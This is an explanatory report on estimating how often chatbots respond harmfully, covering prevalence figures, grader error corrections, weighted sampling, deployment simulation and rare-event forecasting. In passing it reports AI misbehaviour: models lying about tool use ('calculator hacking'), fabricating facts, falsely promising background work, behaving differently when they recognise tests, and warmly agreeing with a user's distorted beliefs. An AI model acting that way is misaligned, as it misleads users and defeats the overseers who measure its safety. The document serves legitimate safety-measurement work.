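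| Denominator | Question it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | How much of the traffic is of this kind? | Whether it comes from many users or a few |
| All conversations | How often does a conversation go wrong? | That a long conversation has more chances to go wrong |
| Users active in a week | How many people may need help? | Whether a person wrote one such message or fifty |
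| Conversations on the subject | How well does the model respond when it matters? | How many such conversations there are |

### Distress, poor responses and harm

The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning measures exposure. It does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal or responded badly. The share might rise because people came to trust ChatGPT more and confided in it more often. Researchers can also use such figures to study national trends, as a later section discusses.

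Developers can also estimate the share of responses that fall short of the behaviour they want. OpenAI estimated that its updates had reduced this share in real traffic by 65% for both difficult mental-health conversations and suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it didn't say what the share had been, so the reductions don't show how common these responses still are. A 65% reduction would leave 3,500 per 100,000 responses falling short if the share had been one in ten, but 35 per 100,000 if it had been one in a thousand.

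OpenAI also decides what counts as falling short. The company wrote guides that describe good and bad responses, and it uses them to train and grade the model. The model may therefore have improved more at following the guides than at helping people.

As a partly independent check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. These reductions are smaller than those OpenAI estimated in real traffic, but the clinicians' comparison used a different baseline model and harder conversations, so the figures don't contradict each other.

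The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This is better than the 58% expected if two people each called 70% of responses acceptable at random. Still, about a quarter of the judgements depended on who made them, so changing the panel could move the result by a few points.

Neither quantity measures the harm that follows, such as injury or death, and OpenAI gave no estimate of it. A person may ignore a poor response or die despite receiving a good one. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a court has combined a number of them into one proceeding in California. The lawsuits may establish what happened to particular people, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs.

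OpenAI warned that its October estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. The conversations it was counting are rare, so small differences in measurement have a large effect on the estimates.

### Newer figures

By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be more than 1.35 million people, but OpenAI gave no new percentage in its updates that February and in May.

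The May update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), instead reports improvements on internal tests. In long simulated conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests of whether the model could recognise a risk that emerged over several separate conversations, they rose by 39% and 52%, respectively. These results are useful signs of progress on a real weakness, but they don't measure how often unsafe responses occur in everyday use.

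The Decoder reports on a study in which Anthropic measured how often its model Claude, in real conversations, gave responses that could undermine a user's own judgement. For example, a user asks whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude says yes without asking any questions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.08%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, 1 in 2,100 (0.05%) to distort their values, and 1 in 6,000 (0.02%) to distort their actions.

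These rates describe the model's behaviour, so they come closer to measuring poor responses than OpenAI's 0.15% does. They still measure the potential for harm, not what users went on to believe or do. Comparing them with OpenAI's figures would not show which chatbot is safer, because the companies counted different events and divided by different totals.

In a later study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. The filter prevents a few very active users from dominating the results. But if the worst problems occur among people who talk to Claude for hours every day, it also makes those problems look rarer as a share of conversations.

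Exposure can be low as well as hard to measure. In another study, Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Outside researchers have begun to get some access to such data. In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic let them write a fixed set of questions, which Claude answered for each conversation in a sample. The researchers chose what to measure, but they depended on Anthropic's own model to read the conversations.

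### Test sets and real traffic

Most published safety scores are defect rates measured on test sets rather than real traffic. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023) described an early automated method at Microsoft in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*. Experts wrote templates for conversations likely to produce harmful responses. One language model played the user, the model under test replied, and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the result. The experts could, for instance, have violent content rated from 1 to 10 and count scores of 7 or more as defects.

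Magooda and colleagues tested three models and found that one reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant cases, while the other two did so in 17.9%. Most users never ask for lyrics, so the first figure does not mean that nearly half of all conversations with that model leaked them. The rates are still useful for comparing the models because all three faced the same cases, which is why Magooda and colleagues call defect rates relative measurements.

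They also warn that harm is still possible when the rate is 0%. Such a rate means only that the system did not appear to fail any of the tests. Users may do things that nobody thought to test, and the grader may miss failures. In one check by Magooda and colleagues, GPT-4 and human graders gave the same score on a five-point scale in only 60% of 266 examples. An answer that passes can also lead to harm, as the example of the correct adult dose showed.

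The opposite mistake is to read a poor test score as a high rate of failure in everyday use. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and the score covered more than whether the model directed people to helplines. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time.

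OpenAI published results from both sources, so we can compare how much the same update improved each. The test failure rates below are 100% minus the published compliance scores.

| Subject | Failures on the test set, before and after | Reduction on the test set | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
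| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | About 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the improvement was larger on the test set than in real traffic. One would expect this if developers concentrate on the kinds of failure in their tests.

Test sets and real traffic can even give opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two new models with their predecessors on test sets and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test set but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the second result. Both results can be true because the test conversations are typically very long and begin with bad responses from earlier models, which makes them close to a worst case, whereas most real conversations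 are more ordinary. A developer needs the test set to see how a model behaves in rare, extreme conversations, and real traffic to measure how often problems occur.

OpenAI's other comparisons of this kind on real traffic were mostly inconclusive, because bad responses are rare and the A/B tests were small. Developers have therefore tried to forecast, before release, how often a model will respond badly in real use, as the next section describes.

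### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 random conversations and finds no bad responses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one bad response. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/*n* after zero events in *n* independent cases.

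To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 random conversations with no failures. A service with 100 million conversations a week could meet that standard and still have almost 10,000 failures a week.

Meta faces a similar problem with rare violations, for which it publishes only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for views of terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would justify that limit. Meta cautions that such limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point without any real change on the platform. Reviewing fewer views, for instance, would raise the limit.

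The rule applies only to cases like those in the sample. A thousand passes on a test set give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for prompts of the same kind, but no limit for the prompts that real users write.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far have assumed that graders are right. How often they are depends on their *recall*, the share of harmful cases that they flag, and their *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that they do not flag. For example, a grader with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% might check a million messages, 0.05% of which are harmful.

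| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 998,500 | 999,500 |
| All messages | 1,400 | 998,600 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the grader's flags are false, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, because there are so many harmless messages. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 400 ÷ 1,400, or about 29%. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

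How much false flags matter depends on how the flags are used. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans for signs of suicide and self-harm so that the product can direct users to support. A false flag there may do little damage, since it takes only a moment of the user's attention. But if a company used the same flags to estimate prevalence, it would report 0.14% when the true rate was 0.05%.

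False flags can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the developer halves the number of harmful messages, the grader will still raise about 1,000 false flags, so the total number of flags will fall by only 14%, from 1,400 to 1,200.

A correction exists for this. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

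corrected prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false flags that one would expect if every message were harmless. The bottom line then allows for the real cases that the grader misses. In the example, the flag rate is 0.14%, and the correction recovers the true value:

(0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 ÷ 0.799 ≈ 0.05%

The result depends heavily on knowing the specificity. The table shows how the result changes if the developer observes the same 1,400 flags but assumes slightly different error rates.

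| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% (the true value) | 0.05% |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.11% |
| 80% | 99.85% | Below zero, which is impossible |
| 70% | 99.9% | 0.06% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity more than doubles the estimate, while an error of 10 points in the recall barely changes it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from their work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. For rare violations, they watch the rate of false flags at least as closely as the recall. They usually report the uncorrected figure, but as a rule of thumb they apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example above, the false-flag rate is about seven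 tenths of the measured prevalence.

To estimate specificity, people have to label a calibration set of messages that the grader has also labelled. If they check 1,000 harmless messages and find one false flag, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 99.4% to nearly 100%, a range far too wide to be of use here. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Without their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

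[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)²

Here *p* is the flag rate among *n* messages, *θ* the corrected prevalence, *s* the specificity and *r* the recall. The calibration set contains *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful messages. If people label 10,000 harmless and 500 harmful messages, the 95% interval for the example runs from zero to about 0.13%, even though the grader has labelled a million messages. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity term, so running the grader on another million messages would hardly narrow the interval.

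The correction also becomes unstable if the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1. If specificity is close to 100%, dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about 1.25 when recall is 80% and by about 5 when recall is 20%. The same paper notes that a developer can reuse a calibration set for a new model only if the grader's error rates stay the same. If the new model's failures are subtler, recall will drop, and the developer may mistake the fall in detected failures for an improvement in safety.

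Low recall is a practical problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language models that grade agents handling customer transactions, and reports a recall of roughly 20% for one grader. In one case the grader reported no defects at all. The correction cannot help there because, if specificity is perfect, a flag rate of zero gives a corrected prevalence of zero whatever the recall is.

The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true prevalence. That is right if the grader's recall is unknown, but slightly too strong if it is known, because the rule of three then gives an upper limit on prevalence of 3 ÷ (*n* × recall). If a grader catches one failure in five, zero flags in 10,000 cases would limit the prevalence to 0.15%, compared with 0.03% for a perfect grader. The limit fails if the grader never catches some kinds of failure, because a larger sample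 will not reveal them.

Developers seldom publish recall. OpenAI can alert parents when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm, for example, but Common Sense Media points out that the public doesn't know how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

### Finding rare cases without distorting the rate

A grader with many false flags is poor at measuring prevalence directly, but it can help people choose what to read. In the example, people who read 10,000 random messages would find only about five harmful ones. They would find many more by reading only the flagged messages, but 29% of those are harmful, compared with about 0.05% of all traffic.

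*Weighted sampling* solves this by reading a larger share of the suspicious items and giving each of them less weight. Suppose people read all 1,400 flagged messages and a random 10,000 of the 998,600 others. They will find 400 harmful messages among the flagged ones and, on average, one among the rest. Each flagged message counts once because all of them were read. Each of the others had about a 1 in 100 chance of being read, so it counts 100 times. The estimate is 400 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 500 harmful messages in a million, or 0.05%, which is the true rate.

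The general rule is to weight each selected item by one divided by its probability of selection. This keeps the estimate correct on average even if the grader is inaccurate, as long as every item has some chance of selection and the final labels are correct. If people had skipped the unflagged messages, they would have missed 100 of the 500 harmful ones every time.

The table compares three ways to estimate the prevalence in the example to within about 0.02 percentage points, assuming that people label messages correctly.

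| Method | Messages that people must label |
|---|---|
| Let the grader label a million messages and apply the correction | About 190,000 harmless ones, plus a few hundred harmful ones |
| Read a simple random sample | About 48,000 |
| Read all flagged messages and a random sample of the others | About 11,400 |

The correction comes last because the grader's false-flag rate is twice the prevalence, so measuring its errors takes more work than counting the harmful messages directly. The correction would do better for more common events. The figure for weighted sampling is approximate because it depends on finding about one harmful message among 10,000 unflagged ones. In more than a third of such samples, people would find none, and the estimate would then be 0.04%.

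Meta uses a simple form of weighted sampling. If people see more violations in Facebook's groups than in the main feed, it samples views in groups more heavily. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues weight individual posts. They select each post with a probability that depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. They also add a small constant so that even a post with a very low score has some chance of selection. Over a year of daily use, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

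Relying too heavily on the risk score can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they raised the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few posts with a tiny chance of selection then carry very large weights, so the estimate jumps whenever one of them turns out to be a violation. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate correct on average.

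A risk score can also come from signals other than a safety classifier, such as a decline in the user's mood. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Some involved problems that no test had been looking for, such as a model that kept a user waiting for hours by promising to work in the background, which it could not do. Reading such conversations is a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but to estimate how common these failures are, OpenAI would also have to sample conversations in which the user's mood did not change.

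Pinterest now has a language model label the selected posts, which makes daily estimates affordable but brings back the problem of false flags. The system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a week's average, relative to the usual level, and it alerts an on-call engineer when a change exceeds the limit for the relevant policy. Because false flags inflate the estimate for a rare violation, staff check a sudden rise before accepting that users are seeing more harmful content. They rerun the labelling on the same posts, and experts review the posts that contributed most to the rise.

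## Estimating harm rates before release

Developers can estimate how often a model fails by sampling real traffic, but only after people start using it. Before release, they have to predict the failure rate, mostly from test scores.

### The gap between test scores and real rates

OpenAI reports how often each new model fails on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compare these failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic. The table shows how both rates changed from GPT-5.2 to its successor, GPT-5.4.

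| Type of failure | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its failure rate in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, says that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

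The gap between the test and real use varies, which makes it harder to correct than a constant gap would be. Harassment looks three times as common as sexual content on the test, but it is the rarer of the two in real use. Failures involving violent wrongdoing rose on the test but fell by more than a third in real use. Neither model failed any extremism prompts on the test, but the rate in real use rose more than fivefold. The earlier rate is probably based on only a couple of cases.

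Test sets also cover only the failures somebody thought of. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Nobody had written a test for this behavior, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking".

Models can often recognise a test, too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one test transcript and one real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or it may behave worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. The developer therefore cannot assume either that a test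 score is too optimistic or that it is too pessimistic.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation replaces the test set with ordinary traffic. It has five steps:

1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers in place of the old one.
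3. **Look for new failures.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of failure. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic.

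Keeping the graders fixed stops the developer from changing what counts as a failure between the forecast and the check. But if the graders miss the same failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are too low.

The dose chatbot's sample might include a conversation in which a parent asked about fever syrup and gave the child's weight when the old model asked for it. The new model would then state a dose, even though it might never have asked for the weight itself. The simulation also stops before the parent can reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

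The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. The results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic because the study excluded business customers, programs that call the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

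### How the forecasts turned out

When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the 13 cases that the challenging prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the scores could not indicate a direction.

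The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
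|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted the change in the first row, where lies about tools, such as invented search results, became three times as common. Its worst failure was in the last row. It predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the prediction. A developer who assumed no change would have been wrong by a factor of three.

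Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that rates would stay the same. It scored better on 11, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the eleven where it changed more.

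This also makes the 84% and 92% less impressive. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer cannot rely only on the forecasts for those rates. Over all 27 changes that both methods covered, the simulation got 20 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the prompts got 9, little better than chance. Getting the direction of a small change wrong usually does less damage, but a developer learns very little from a forecast of a small rise.

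The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. The first set did not beat either the challenging prompts or the no-change assumption at the 5% level. The second set did beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts' forecasts look worse than they were. The correction raised the p-value to 0.047, and the team does not count the corrected result as confirmation.

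Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors appeared again, so they came from differences between the simulator and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects the errors arose because the software that generated the replies differed from the live version, and says it has since fixed this difference.

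Changes in what users ask will be harder to fix. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks.

OpenAI already publishes such forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated that 0.056% of replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have "significant biases". It also expects the real rate to be lower, because the forecast doesn't account for filters and other safeguards outside the model.

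### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they run commands, edit files and contact other systems. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, it could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools. It gives that model a record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

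Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests the simulations with all the aids were realistic, but a simulation that a language model can't distinguish from the real thing can still give the wrong failure rate.

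Other companies have used simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents by giving them made-up responses when they call a tool that would change a record. These tests catch broken tool calls within minutes, but they don't test the bank's own systems. Nubank uses them to screen new versions of the agents and relies on live data to judge how customers fare.

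Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a more recent simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol and never tried to bypass an automatic safety review. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

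### Does the model notice the simulation?

Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in ordinary tests and in real traffic.

| Sign of recognition | Ordinary tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Its written reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Its reasoning says that this is a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

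In simulated traffic, the model labelled 5.1% of transcripts as tests, and the other two signs also occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The detector often reacted to obvious features of the ordinary tests, such as exam-style questions.

But the comparison was easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas in a forecast an older model has written the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed to other models. The effect persisted when they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI does when it replays GPT-5.2's traffic with GPT-5.4. This should help, but nobody has shown that it eliminates the problem.

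A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always distort a forecast. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If real users set the same task, the model will be suspicious in real use too, so the test still represents that use. Many of the real ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

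Another developer has adopted the comparison with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the Beam model mentions being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in deployment. The exception is tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, because Beam sometimes points out the attempt. As Li and colleagues note, counting these mentions gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it.

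### A version for outsiders

Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make such forecasts without ChatGPT's private traffic. They repeated their forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, a public dataset. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for ranking models. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. When graders couldn't see it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour was 3.1 rather than 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

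OpenAI found that the forecasts were least accurate for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use has moved furthest from WildChat. It is also unclear how well the method works for other companies' models, because OpenAI's older models wrote the replies in WildChat and only a model's developer can check a forecast against its private traffic.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is:

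1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations would appear about ten times a week in a service with 100 million weekly conversations. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The audit for unknown failures is less sensitive. After examining about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above roughly 1 in 35,000. That limit assumes the audit finds everything that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in retrospect, which is weak support because calculator hacking was fairly common.

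A failure can be rare because few users write the prompt that triggers it, or because the model rarely gives the bad reply to an ordinary prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address rare prompts. They estimate the probability that each test prompt would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. Even a probability far below 1% can be informative. They then measure how the probability grows among the riskiest prompts and extend that trend.

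If one prompt in *n* has a failure probability of at least *p*, they assume that for large *n*:

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

Here *C* and *k* are constants. A suitable transformation turns the formula into a straight line, which they fit to the ten riskiest test prompts. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in 100 to 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

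| Riskiest prompt in | Probability of a bad reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a million users' prompts probably include one that fails about once in every 15 attempts.

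Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so forecasting from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones remains untested.

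The method also assumes that the trend continues and that the test prompts include the kinds that are riskiest in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the other prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

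Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. But because the forecast becomes a training target, the model may become predictable only on the prompts used in training. They checked the results on new tasks and blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier.

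Rare replies need a different method. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% when asked 10,000 times each. To avoid asking so often, they altered the model internally to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and gave each reply a weight:

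weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability from the altered model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 on average, and the altered version 1 time in 10. In 500 samples, the altered model would give about 50 harmful replies. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would have only about a 5% chance of giving even one harmful reply in 500 samples. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method, but it requires access to the model's internals.

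An accurate estimate for one prompt can still be a poor predictor of harm in real use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. To estimate harm in real use, a developer would have to estimate the risk for many prompts and know how often people write each kind.

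Later methods cover much rarer events, but under conditions further from ordinary use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for small models, fixed prompts and events that a computer could check exactly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for very long or repetitive replies to artificial prompts generated from a known distribution, which requires no access to a model's internals. They say their results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

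Deployment simulation could supply the realistic prompts that these methods lack. Williams and colleagues suggest using weighted sampling to replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. But if a new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old conversations may contain no requests for it, and weighting can't correct for missing prompts.

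## Harms to users that conversation logs do not show

Traffic samples and forecasts both count bad replies. Counting works for wrong medicine doses, because anyone with the medicine's leaflet can check a reply, but it works much less well for emotional dependence, distorted beliefs and loss of judgement.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot most evenings whether his colleagues dislike him, and each reply is warm and mildly agrees with him. After two months, he may have stopped talking to anyone else about his day, become convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him, or become unable to answer an email without asking the chatbot first. No single reply would have caused this, and another user could get the same replies, feel reassured and go back to having lunch with the team. If the man sends his manager an angry letter that the chatbot drafted, the log will contain the draft but no record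 that he sent it or of what happened next.

Researchers have looked for risky behaviour in a model's replies, rated whole conversations for their potential to do harm, and measured what happens to people. The last method comes closest to measuring harm itself, but it costs the most.

### Risk factors in the model's replies

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, make no attempt to detect harm itself. They look for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a grader can recognise in a single reply. In four of them the model presents itself as human, by claiming consciousness, emotions, a physical body or a life history. The other four concern its relationship with the user:

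- **Attachment reinforcement:** the model asks the user to stay or come back because it would otherwise be lonely.
- **Human-replacement encouragement:** it presents itself as better than friends or family.
- **Unconditional-agreement promise:** it commits to taking the user's side whatever the evidence.
- **Privacy-violation encouragement:** it helps the user spy on or expose somebody else.

A developer can change all eight, and nobody has to label users' private messages to find them.

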